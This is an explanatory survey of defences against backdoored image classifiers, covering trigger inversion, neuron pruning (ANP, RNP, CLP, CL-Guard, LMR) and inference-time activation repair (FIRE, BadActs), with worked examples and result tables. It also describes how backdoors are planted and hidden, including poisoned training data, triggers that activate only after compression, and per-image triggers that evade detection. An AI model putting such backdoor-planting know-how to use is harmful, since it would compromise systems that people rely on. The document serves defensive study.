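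Several later methods reduce the time this search takes. K-Arm, from the Purdue team, switches between classes as it searches, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. Object detectors take longer to scan because a trigger can affect any of many boxes in a picture. Reese and colleagues report that older scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector when the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes as it goes, needed a few hundred seconds. Searching for triggers in language models raises other problems, since words can't change gradually as pixels can.

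Ex-Ray addresses false alarms like the antlers. Given a pattern that makes the network classify cats as dogs, it finds the neurons that distinguish ordinary cats from ordinary dogs by swapping activations between the two until the network swaps its answers. It then does the same for cats with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern is probably just a natural dog feature. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

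Abbasi and colleagues conclude that reverse-engineering methods work against reusable patches but struggle when each image gets its own trigger. One response is to search for triggers other than patches. FeatureRE adds constraints on the network's internal features and reached 93% detection accuracy on attacks that included WaNet, which warps images. UNICORN also learns a transformation of the image, so it can look for triggers in an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

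Neural Cleanse still works on some new attacks. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse easily detected most of the paper's backdoored models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes near-perfect results for DeBackdoor, a newer search method for defenders with very little data. But *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that both methods classified its backdoored models as clean when the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image.

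Small datasets may also make these methods look better than they are. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. In their own experiments, success on easy datasets didn't carry over to harder ones. ABS was tested for false alarms on only one clean ImageNet model.

Detection has advanced further than repair. ABS and DECREE flag backdoored models but don't repair them, and Reese and colleagues still consider the problem of removing a backdoor without harming normal performance unsolved. The methods tested in TrojAI could weaken a backdoor, but the defender couldn't be sure that it was gone.

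## Adversarial and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: removing neurons by sensitivity

Trigger inversion gets harder when the trigger is faint or differs from image to image. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang change the network's weights instead of the images. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), removes neurons if a modest change to their weights can make the network misclassify clean images. The defender needs the trained network and a small set of trusted images, and does no fine-tuning.

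### Disturbing the weights

ANP multiplies the incoming weights of each neuron by $1+\delta$ and its constant by $1+\xi$, where both $\delta$ and $\xi$ lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, each can grow or shrink by up to 40%. Let $L$ be the network's error on the trusted set, $w$ and $b$ its weights and constants, and $\odot$ multiplication neuron by neuron. The most harmful disturbance solves

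$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Wu and Wang solved this for three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a clean one, one with a patch backdoor, and one with an input-aware backdoor, which generates a different trigger for every image. At any given $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. Most of their errors were predictions of the target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The clean network's errors were mostly predictions of an unrelated class.

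Poisoning also makes the target class larger than the others, and this imbalance alone could have caused the drift. In the patch attack, the target class had 7,250 training images and every other class had 4,750. Wu and Wang therefore trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, using extra genuine images. It was about as stable as the ordinary clean network, so the backdoor itself seems to cause the sensitivity.

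They attribute this to backdoor neurons being inactive on clean data. Such a neuron already has a strong connection to the target class, and rescaling its weights can be enough to make it fire without a trigger.

### The objective and the updates

ANP gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights, and looks for masks that keep the network accurate both with and without a disturbance:

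$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary error of the masked network, and the second is its error under the worst disturbance. Wu and Wang balance them with a weight of $\alpha = 0.2$, which puts most of the emphasis on the second.

The method alternates between harming the network and protecting it:

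1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of trusted images and choose a random disturbance within the limit.
3. Move each $\delta$ and $\xi$ by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error, then cut back any value that exceeds the limit.
4. Hold the disturbance fixed and adjust the masks slightly to lower the objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 2,000 times in all. Then prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and set the other masks back to 1.

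Adversarial Neuron Pruning masks neurons and leaves the weights unchanged. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask, so Wu and Wang think a few hundred images are enough to choose the masks.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard range, which would undo the disturbance. In networks that use it, ANP disturbs and masks the normalisation layer's scale and shift instead.

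### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network classifies an image of a stop sign as either "stop" or "speed limit". Neuron A responds to the octagonal shape and adds one point to the "stop" score per unit of activation. Its weighted input is 4 and its constant is 0, so it outputs 4.

Neuron B responds mainly to stickers and adds five points to the "speed limit" score for each unit it outputs. Its constant is −2.2. On a clean sign its weighted input is 2, so the sum is negative and B outputs 0. A sticker raises the weighted input to 5 and the output to 2.8.

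Now allow changes of up to 50%, so $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Picture | Disturbance | Output of A | Output of B | Lead of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean sign | A only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean sign | B only | 4 | 1.9 | −5.5 |
| Sign with sticker | None | 4 | 2.8 | −10 |

Halving A's weights leaves the answer correct. Disturbing B gives it an output of $1.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2.2 = 1.9$, and the network misclassifies a clean stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

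Lowering A's mask would reduce the lead of "stop" with or without a disturbance, so the updates keep it at 1. Lowering B's mask weakens the disturbance and does not change the output on an undisturbed clean sign, where B outputs zero. B's disturbed output is $2(m_B + 0.5) - 1.1$, which reaches zero at $m_B = 0.05$. That is below 0.2, so ANP prunes B and keeps A. "Stop" then leads by 4 even on a sign with a sticker.

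Fine-Pruning would also remove B, because B is inactive on clean signs. If B were moderately active on them, Fine-Pruning would keep it, but pruning by sensitivity would still remove it because B strongly pushes the output towards "speed limit".

The example depends on B's weighted input and constant nearly cancelling. If both were negative, rescaling B alone could not activate it, although changes in earlier layers might.

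### ANP on CIFAR-10

Wu and Wang tested ANP on ResNet-18 with 500 trusted images, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five runs, with clean accuracy in brackets. The fine-tuning column uses the higher of two learning rates they tried.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.0% (93.7%) | 3.0% (87.2%) | 5.3% (92.2%) | 0.5% (90.2%) |
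| Blended noise | 100.0% (94.8%) | 10.2% (89.0%) | 65.4% (92.4%) | 0.5% (93.4%) |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.5% (93.9%) | 1.7% (84.9%) | 20.7% (91.6%) | 0.9% (92.6%) |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.9% (94.1%) | 1.8% (83.8%) | 32.4% (92.3%) | 0.9% (92.8%) |
| Clean-label patch | 99.9% (93.8%) | 1.2% (88.3%) | 3.4% (91.9%) | 4.0% (92.7%) |
| Clean-label wave | 94.3% (93.6%) | 0.4% (88.6%) | 0.3% (91.6%) | 0.3% (93.4%) |

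Aggressive fine-tuning removed most of these backdoors too, but it lowered accuracy by seven points on average, compared with 1.5 for ANP. With only 50 trusted images, ANP still kept the attack success rate at or below 5.7%, though accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%.

A more thorough search for the worst disturbance doesn't always give a better repair. Against blended noise with $\epsilon = 0.1$, one step per batch left the attack success rate at 65%, while ten steps cut it to 0.9%. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, one step cut it to 0.5%, but ten steps left it at 31%. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a large disturbance makes ordinary neurons sensitive too, so ANP can no longer distinguish them from the backdoor neurons.

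### Unlearning and recovery

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) damages the network more drastically. Li, Lyu and colleagues (*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, 2023) first make the network forget its ordinary task, then identify the filters that hinder its recovery.

1. **Unlearn.** Train all the weights $\theta$ to raise the error on the trusted set, and stop when accuracy is down to chance. Call the damaged weights $\hat\theta$.
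2. **Recover.** Freeze $\hat\theta$, give each filter a mask between 0 and 1, and adjust only the masks to lower the error on the same images:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} L(m\odot\hat\theta)$$

3. **Prune.** Go back to the original network and remove the filters with low masks.

Unlearning uses only clean images, so it mostly damages the features the network uses to classify them. The backdoor stays largely intact, and the damaged network tends to assign every image to the target class, so the defender can see which class the attacker chose.

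Recovery would be useless if it could adjust every weight, because it would reverse the damage, so it adjusts only the masks. Li and colleagues say the network then has to reuse its backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features, and that this drives those neurons' masks towards zero.

There may be a simpler explanation. The masks start at 1 and can't go higher, so recovery can only turn filters down. If the damaged network classifies every image as a speed-limit sign, the quickest way to reduce its error is to turn down the filters that push images towards "speed limit". This explanation fits attacks with a single target class, but it is less clear why RNP also works on all-to-all attacks, where it cut three attack success rates from 84–92% to 1–12%.

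Unlearning and recovery are both necessary. When Li and colleagues skipped unlearning, the attack success rate stayed above 90% for all five attacks they tried. When they skipped recovery and pruned straight from the damaged network, the backdoors disappeared but accuracy fell to between 12% and 41%.

The defender still has to choose the mask value below which neurons are removed. On a patch backdoor, a cut-off of 0.65 removed 23 neurons and left the attack success rate at 81%, while a cut-off of 0.7 removed 41 and reduced the rate to 0.2%. The defender can measure only accuracy, which differed little between the two cut-offs (92.8% and 92.2%). Li and colleagues therefore prune until accuracy has dropped by about two percentage points.

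### RNP against twelve attacks

Li and colleagues also used ResNet-18 and 500 trusted images, but added several harder attacks. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 15.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Trojan (trigger designed to excite chosen neurons) | 99.9% | 56.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Blended noise | 100.0% | 68.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
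| Clean-label patch | 100.0% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Clean-label wave | 90.9% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Input-aware | 100.0% | 41.7% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.1% | 68.9% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| Feature collision | 100.0% | 98.5% | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| DFST (change of image style) | 100.0% | 88.8% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| AWP (direct change to weights) | 94.4% | 23.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| LIRA (learned invisible trigger) | 100.0% | 87.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |
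| Adaptive blend | 71.9% | 85.2% | 23.7% | 1.1% |
| Average | 96.3% | 56.5% | 14.2% | 5.0% |

Average clean accuracy was 93.5% before repair, 85.8% after Fine-Pruning, 90.6% after ANP and 92.2% after RNP. RNP also removed fewer neurons than ANP in every case. For the patch, for example, it removed 41 neurons, compared with 94 for ANP.

Much of RNP's lead comes from the feature-collision attack, which makes backdoor features overlap with clean ones inside the network. Without that attack, the averages are 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP. Li and colleagues suspect that disturbing the weights can't single out the backdoor neurons when the features overlap so closely.

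RNP works less well when few training images are poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set, it left the patch attack with a success rate of 5.3% and the network with an accuracy of 84.8%. ANP did far worse, with an attack success rate of 75.8% and an accuracy of 59.4%. With 250 poisoned images, RNP's accuracy fell to 56.3%, and fine-tuning afterwards raised it only to 77.3%. Neither method worked well on EfficientNet, a compact network with little spare capacity. RNP lowered its accuracy from about 76% to between 64% and 68%, and ANP lowered it to 34% or less.

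A larger trusted set can also lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave RNP 10% of the clean data instead of 1%, accuracy fell below 30% for some attacks, including the input-aware and clean-label patch attacks. They suspect that triggers covering the whole image can be confused with clean features, so unlearning on more clean images makes RNP more likely to prune clean neurons.

### Channel Lipschitz Pruning: no data at all

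Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, judge channels from the weights alone. A small sticker has to cause a large change inside the network, so some channels must be able to react strongly to small changes in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest change in its output per unit of change in the input. It is hard to compute exactly, but for channel $k$ in layer $\ell$ it can't exceed

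$$\|w_k\|\prod_{i=1}^{\ell-1}\sigma(W_i),$$

where $w_k$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W_i)$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any vector. All channels in a layer share the product, so comparing them only requires a similar measure of each channel's own weights. Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) removes those that lie more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's average, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10.

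The calculation takes under three seconds on an ordinary processor. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the method left an average attack success rate of 2.8% over seven CIFAR-10 attacks and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. They report an average success rate of 18.2% for ANP, but their table has identical figures for ANP and another method on three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error.

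CLP works only if the backdoor leaves unusually large weights. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) found that CLP left attack success rates between 59% and 66% for feature collision, DFST and LIRA. The paper's own method, MNP, keeps RNP's unlearning and recovery but adds a penalty for keeping filters with large weights. CLP's threshold $u$ also depends on the network. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which a defender with no data cannot determine.

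### CL-Guard: protecting the neurons that clean images need

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the neurons that matter most for clean images and rebuilds the network around them, so it doesn't have to identify the backdoor neurons.

CL-Guard first estimates how much each neuron contributes to the prediction for each trusted image by tracing the output back through the layers. In each layer, it gives the top quarter of neurons a grade of 2, the next quarter 1 and the rest 0, then combines these grades over images and classes. It keeps every neuron with a final grade of 2, about 30% of the network, and adds randomly chosen grade-1 neurons to reach 60%. It repeats the random draw several times and keeps the one with the best accuracy.

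Next, CL-Guard switches off the other 40% and trains the rest on clean data. This weakens the backdoor but lowers accuracy. To recover accuracy, it trains two versions of the network together, a sparse one and a full one, which share most of their weights but have separate final classifiers. Each learns from the trusted labels and from the other's outputs. CL-Guard gradually adds strong neurons from the full version to the sparse one, which the defender keeps.

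Xiao and colleagues warn that a backdoor neuron may rank highly for the target class alone. Yet when a neuron's grades differ between classes, their rule keeps the highest grade, which would protect such a neuron. This seems to work against the design, though the training that follows may make up for it.

With 10% of the clean data, CL-Guard left an average attack success rate of 2.6% over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% over nine on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-Pruning left 23.2% and 37.8%, and ANP left 81.5% and 67.2%. A fine-tuning method called I-BAU came fairly close on CIFAR-10, with 5.8%, but no other tested method averaged below 25% on Tiny ImageNet. CL-Guard's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 52.5%, about five points below that of the backdoored networks.

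### Logit-Margin Repulsion: pushing the target class away

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, also from 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues used RNP's unlearning step only to find the target class. A logit is the raw score a classifier gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. A backdoor raises the target class's logit above all the others. Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) trains the network to keep that logit so low on clean images that the trigger can't raise it above the others.

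Let $c$ be the suspected target class and $z_j$ the logit of class $j$. For every trusted image from another class, LMR adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j\neq c} z_j + m_1\big).$$

The penalty disappears once class $c$ trails the leading class by at least $m_1$, which is 3 by default. A second penalty applies when an image's true class leads by less than 0.5. LMR also excludes images of class $c$ from the ordinary training error to avoid strengthening that class.

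The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* derives how large the margin must be. The last layer computes $z_j = w_j \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant, and the trigger shifts the latent representation $h(x)$ by some vector $v$. If $q$ is the leading class other than $c$ before the trigger, then the trigger can improve the position of $c$ by at most

$$(w_c - w_q)\cdot v \;\leq\; \|w_c - w_q\|\,\|v\|.$$

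A margin at least this large would block the trigger, but the defender can't measure $v$, so the value of 3 comes from experiments. A wide margin also proves little by itself, because multiplying all the weights in the last layer by ten would increase both the margin and the trigger's effect tenfold. Measurements with real triggers give better evidence. In these, Yang and colleagues found that the training also shortened $v$ and turned it away from the direction that favours class $c$.

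LMR prunes only after this training. It ranks the inputs to the last layer by how much their weights for class $c$ changed during the training, removes those that changed most, and fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy on class $c$. The pruning is meant to keep the backdoor from returning during fine-tuning.

The unlearning step identified the correct target class in every test, across five combinations of network and dataset. All of those networks had a backdoor. The step always outputs a class, so a defender can't use it to determine whether a network is clean.

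On CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data, LMR reduced the average success rate of nine ordinary attacks to 0.5% and lost half a point of accuracy. The average was 3.4% after MNP, 13.6% after RNP and 24.6% after Fine-Pruning. RNP's average was high almost entirely because of DFST, which still succeeded 99.9% of the time; without that attack, the average would be 2.8%. Yang and colleagues planted the DFST backdoor deep in the network, which they say weakens RNP considerably. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the newer pruning methods left similar attack success rates (0.7% for LMR, 1.0% for MNP and 1.4% for RNP), while Fine-Pruning left 11.7%.

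### The same method in different hands

These papers repeatedly test each other's methods on ResNet-18 or a close variant, using CIFAR-10. The average attack success rates vary widely.

| Tested by | Attacks | Clean data | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 6 | 1% | 21.3% | 1.2% | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 | 1% | 39.3% | 18.2% | 2.8% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | 1% | 56.5% | 14.2% | – | 5.0% |
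| Li, Jiang and Yi | 10 | 1% | 60.2% | 14.3% | 21.4% | 5.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 11 | 10% | 23.2% | 81.5% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 9 | 1% | 24.6% | – | – | 13.6% |

(Li, Jiang and Yi give RNP's average as 7.6%, but their ten results average 5.8%. CLP used no data in any test.)

ANP and CLP each had their best average in the paper that introduced them. Harder attacks explain part of the difference, but not ANP's 81.5%. That test included the ordinary patch attack, where ANP left attack success at 86.2% and cut accuracy to 58.4%. Wu and Wang had reduced the same kind of attack to 3.3% with the same share of clean data. Xiao and colleagues ran the older methods with the default settings of a public benchmark, and in one attack ANP changed neither accuracy nor attack success. Unsuitable settings are a likely cause, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor could easily choose them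 too.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Companies often compress a network before using it, by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or by pruning it to save computation. An attacker can exploit this by training the network so that the trigger fails in the full version but works in the compressed one. A defender who tests the downloaded network with the actual trigger would then find nothing wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the trigger worked 0.4% of the time in the full network and almost always after pruning half of it.

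They repaired the full networks first, then compressed them and measured the attack success rate.

| What activates the backdoor | No defence | Fine-Pruning | RNP | MNP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 99.7% | 84.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 8-bit quantization, trained with a clean network's outputs | 99.6% | 8.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Pruning half the network | 100.0% | 83.0% | 7.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

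Fine-Pruning and RNP each failed on at least one of these. Yang and colleagues also list MNP among the defences that don't cover compression backdoors, but its average of 2.1% suggests that it does.

Repairing the backdoor that pruning activates reduced accuracy more. On three types of network, LMR lowered the full network's accuracy by four to seven points. After pruning each type at five rates, the attack success rate was below 3% in 13 of the 15 cases. The other two were VGG-16 networks, with attack success rates of 5.0% at a pruning rate of 0.5 and 12.9% at 0.6.

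CL-Guard can also compress the network as part of the repair, keeping anywhere from half to all of its weights. Smaller versions usually lost some accuracy and protection, but they sometimes did better against blended triggers.

### Transformers

ANP, RNP and CLP attach their masks or scores to convolutional channels, and Xiao and colleagues tested CL-Guard only on convolutional networks. LMR works on the final classifier, which image transformers also have. On a vision transformer with the 12-class ImageNet data, LMR cut the success rates of four attacks from over 99% to below 1%. Accuracy fell by three points for LIRA and by less than one point for the other three attacks. There are no matching results for the older pruning methods, so it is unknown whether LMR outperforms them on transformers.

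In one of the four attacks, many triggered images were still misclassified even though the attack success rate was low. The repaired transformer correctly classified 94% of images with a patch, but only 68% of those with a blended pattern.

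## FIRE: correcting activations while the model runs

Pruning and fine-tuning change a network's weights before it is used, but an operator may not be able to change them once the network is in use. *Kill it with FIRE*, by Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, gives the example of a car that uses a backdoored classifier and comes to a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The car can't wait for the network to be retrained, and it can't ignore the sign, so a detector that only rejects suspicious inputs is not enough.

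FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair) changes a suspicious input's activations partway through the network and leaves the weights unchanged. The operator must be able to read and overwrite activations, and needs a small trusted set, by default 100 unlabeled images. FIRE also relies on a separate detector to flag inputs that may contain a trigger, and treats every flagged input as poisoned.

### Subtracting the trigger's shift

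FIRE's hypothesis is that, at some layer, the trigger shifts the latent representation in about the same way whatever the image shows. If $\hat b_\ell$ is an estimate of that shift at layer $\ell$, the correction is

$$\tilde h_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x) - \alpha\,\hat b_\ell,$$

with $\alpha = 1$ by default. The remaining layers then compute a label from the corrected representation. Spectral Signatures looks for a similar direction in training data, but it needs only the line along which poisoned samples lie. FIRE also needs to know which way along the line to move and how far.

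An operator who knew the trigger could run images through the network with and without it and average the differences. In practice the trigger is unknown, so FIRE combines two rougher estimates. The first is the average representation of the flagged inputs, $\mu_{\text{flag}}$, minus that of the trusted images, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$. The second compares the flagged inputs with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, whose average is $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, on the assumption that distortion damages a trigger more than it damages the object in the picture. At each layer,

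$$\hat b = \lambda(\mu_{\text{flag}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}) + (1-\lambda)(\mu_{\text{flag}} - \mu_{\text{dist}}),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. For each flagged input, FIRE does the following:

1. Record the label that the network gives without any correction.
2. At the earliest chosen layer, update the averages with the new input and its distorted copy.
3. Subtract the estimated shift and compute the label again.
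4. If the label has changed, output the new one and stop. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 at the next layer.
5. If no layer changes the label, output the original.

FIRE therefore chooses the layer separately for each input, and accepts the first change of label, right or wrong.

### A stop sign with two activations

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network answers "stop" if the first is larger and "speed limit" if the second is. A clean stop sign has the representation (6, 2). A sticker shifts it by (1, 7) to (7, 9), so the network answers "speed limit".

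Let the flagged inputs also average (7, 9), the trusted images (5, 4) and the distorted copies (5, 2). The two estimates are (2, 5) and (2, 7), and their average is (2, 6). Subtracting it gives

$$(7, 9) - (2, 6) = (5, 3),$$

and the network answers "stop". The estimate is not exact, but it is close enough to restore the label.

If the detector wrongly flags a real speed-limit sign whose activation is at (4, 6), the same correction moves the activation to (2, 0), and the network classifies the sign as a stop sign.

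### When one direction is enough

Ahlers and colleagues first tested the hypothesis with known triggers, averaging the shift over 100 pairs of images. They used seven attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training data. They ran each attack on PreActResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and with German traffic signs, and on the deeper PreActResNet34 with CIFAR-10 only, which makes 21 combinations. They tried the correction at five places, after the first convolutional layer and after each of the network's four blocks.

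The table shows how often PreActResNet18 gave triggered CIFAR-10 images their true label.

| Attack | No defence | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Blended pattern | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| Blind (planted through the training code) | 0.4% | 74.3% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 69.0% | 4.3% | 80.2% |
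| BPP (reduced colours) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 66.6% | 91.0% |
| FTrojan (change in frequencies) | 0.0% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 75.6% | 55.1% | 38.9% | 93.6% |
| Input-aware | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |
| WaNet (warping) | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |

Every attack has at least one layer where a single direction works well. In ten of the 21 combinations, correcting at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. Correcting at a late layer often fails, which Ahlers and colleagues attribute to later layers discarding what the image originally showed.

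The input-aware attack, which uses a new trigger for every image, is the hardest test of the hypothesis. Correcting activations by an average shift does almost nothing before the last block, presumably because different triggers excite different early features. But all the triggers have to produce the same wrong label, so their effects become more alike towards the output. By then, some of the original image may be lost. On traffic signs, the best correction for this attack reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with a clean accuracy of 97.5%, the largest gap in the study.

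WaNet's warping also affects each image differently, but one direction works well after the second and third blocks, though much less well after the fourth. So a single correction can still work against a trigger that varies, if the network turns the trigger into a common signal early enough.

The shifts don't have to be identical. In the two-activation example, suppose one trigger adds 6 to the second activation and another subtracts 6 from the first. The average shift is (−3, 3), and subtracting it restores "stop" in both cases, although neither sign's activations return to (6, 2). With more than two classes, the remaining error could produce a different wrong label.

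In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and keep a separate representation for each. They also knew the triggers. Across 33 backdoored models, subtracting the average shift at one layer, without tuning its strength, restored the true label of 54% of triggered images. For input-aware, WaNet and BPP triggers, a fixed shift again worked less well in early layers.

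They got better results by editing the weights. If $r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the network's running representation with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^\top W,$$

so that no layer could write anything along $r$. This cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The exception was a blended pattern on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time in one model. That trigger is the same in every image, but it covers the whole picture and looks different in each patch, so the network needs several features to detect it. This may be why one direction wasn't enough.

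FIRE has a variant that works more like this edit. Instead of subtracting a fixed amount, it moves each input along $\hat b$ until it is as close as possible to the clean average:

$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) - \frac{(h(x) - \mu_{\text{clean}})\cdot \hat b}{\|\hat b\|^2}\,\hat b.$$

This helped against the patch, blended and frequency triggers but could make results worse for the input-aware attack and WaNet.

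### FIRE without knowing the trigger

In the main test, Ahlers and colleagues fed each network a stream of triggered images and measured accuracy on the first and the tenth. They compared FIRE with two defences that change the image instead of the activations and don't need white-box access. ZIP, from *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023), blurs the input and restores it with a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads its edges.

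The table averages accuracy on triggered images over the seven attacks.

| | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Traffic signs, PreActResNet18 | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet34 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8% | 8.4% | 2.6% | – |
| ZIP | 38.7% | 40.6% | 37.4% | 1.4–1.5 s |
| ShrinkPad | 58.7% | 40.7% | 57.6% | 3–5 ms |
| FIRE, first flagged image | 21.8% | 55.6% | 23.2% | 12–26 ms |
| FIRE, tenth flagged image | 72.8% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 12–26 ms |
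| Clean accuracy before any defence | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.9% | – |

FIRE also needs about a quarter of a second to set up. By the tenth image, it beat ZIP in all 21 combinations and ShrinkPad in 19.

On the first image, however, ShrinkPad did better in 17 of the 21 cases. FIRE starts badly because, with only one flagged input, its formula moves that input exactly halfway between the clean average and the input's own distorted copy, so half of the result doesn't depend on the image. This would help an attacker who needs to fool a car only once. Using ShrinkPad to make the distorted copies largely solves the problem. FIRE then matches ShrinkPad on the first image and, for six of the seven attacks, improves on later images.

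More images don't always help. For the input-aware attack on traffic signs, accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first image to 61.9% on the tenth. Accuracy was also much lower than when the trigger was known. With the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, for instance, it was 64% on the tenth image, compared with 93% for the best layer with a known trigger.

Ahlers and colleagues don't give attack success rates after the correction. A correctly labelled image can't count as a successful attack, so the average success rate for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is at most about 27% by the tenth image. It is probably much lower, because FIRE keeps the attacker's label only if no layer changes it, and removing that label is easier than recovering the right one.

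### What a false alarm costs

FIRE can't reduce accuracy on inputs the detector doesn't flag, because they pass through the network unchanged. But when the detector flags a clean input, FIRE assigns the first different label it can produce, which is wrong if the original label was right. A real speed-limit sign with a sticker on it has the same problem. The tests don't seem to cover that case, since accuracy without a defence was 0% for one attack, which would be impossible if some triggered images belonged to the target class.

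Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which 10% or 20% of the flagged images were clean. Accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell from 72.8% to 71.6% with 10% clean images and to 68.5% with 20%. They don't report what happened to the clean images.

Real streams could contain far more false alarms. Ahlers and colleagues suggest SCALE-UP as a detector. In the FLARE experiments on all-to-one attacks, SCALE-UP found 89.4% of poisoned images but also flagged 22% of clean ones. At those rates, if one input in a hundred had a trigger, about 96% of the flagged inputs would be clean. The shift estimates would then be poor, and FIRE could relabel about a fifth of all clean inputs.

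Methods that alter the image have their own drawbacks. *Mask and Restore* (2023) found that stronger blurring or shrinking disables more triggers but lowers accuracy on clean images. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, note that even restoring an image with a diffusion model can change what it shows.

### BadActs: a normal range for every neuron

Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, correct activations without estimating a direction. They give each neuron $j$ a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$, and pull any activation outside that range back to the nearest limit:

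$$\bar a_j = \min\big(\max(a_j,\, l_j),\, u_j\big).$$

The limits come from clean data but are tighter than the range that clean inputs cover. BadActs narrows them step by step while trying to keep the network's scores on clean inputs the same, and allows accuracy to fall by about three points.

The two-activation example shows why the narrowing matters. Suppose the second activation reaches 8 on some real speed-limit signs. Limiting it to 8 moves the stickered stop sign from (7, 9) to (7, 8), which the network still classifies as "speed limit". Limiting it to 6 moves the stop sign to (7, 6), which the network classifies as "stop", and the network still classifies the real speed-limit sign at (4, 6) correctly.

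BadActs has its own detector, which measures the share of neurons whose activations are within three standard deviations of their clean average. It flags an input if that share is unusually low, with a threshold that flags about 20% of clean inputs. A false alarm does less harm with BadActs than with FIRE, because BadActs leaves an input unchanged if all its activations are within the limits.

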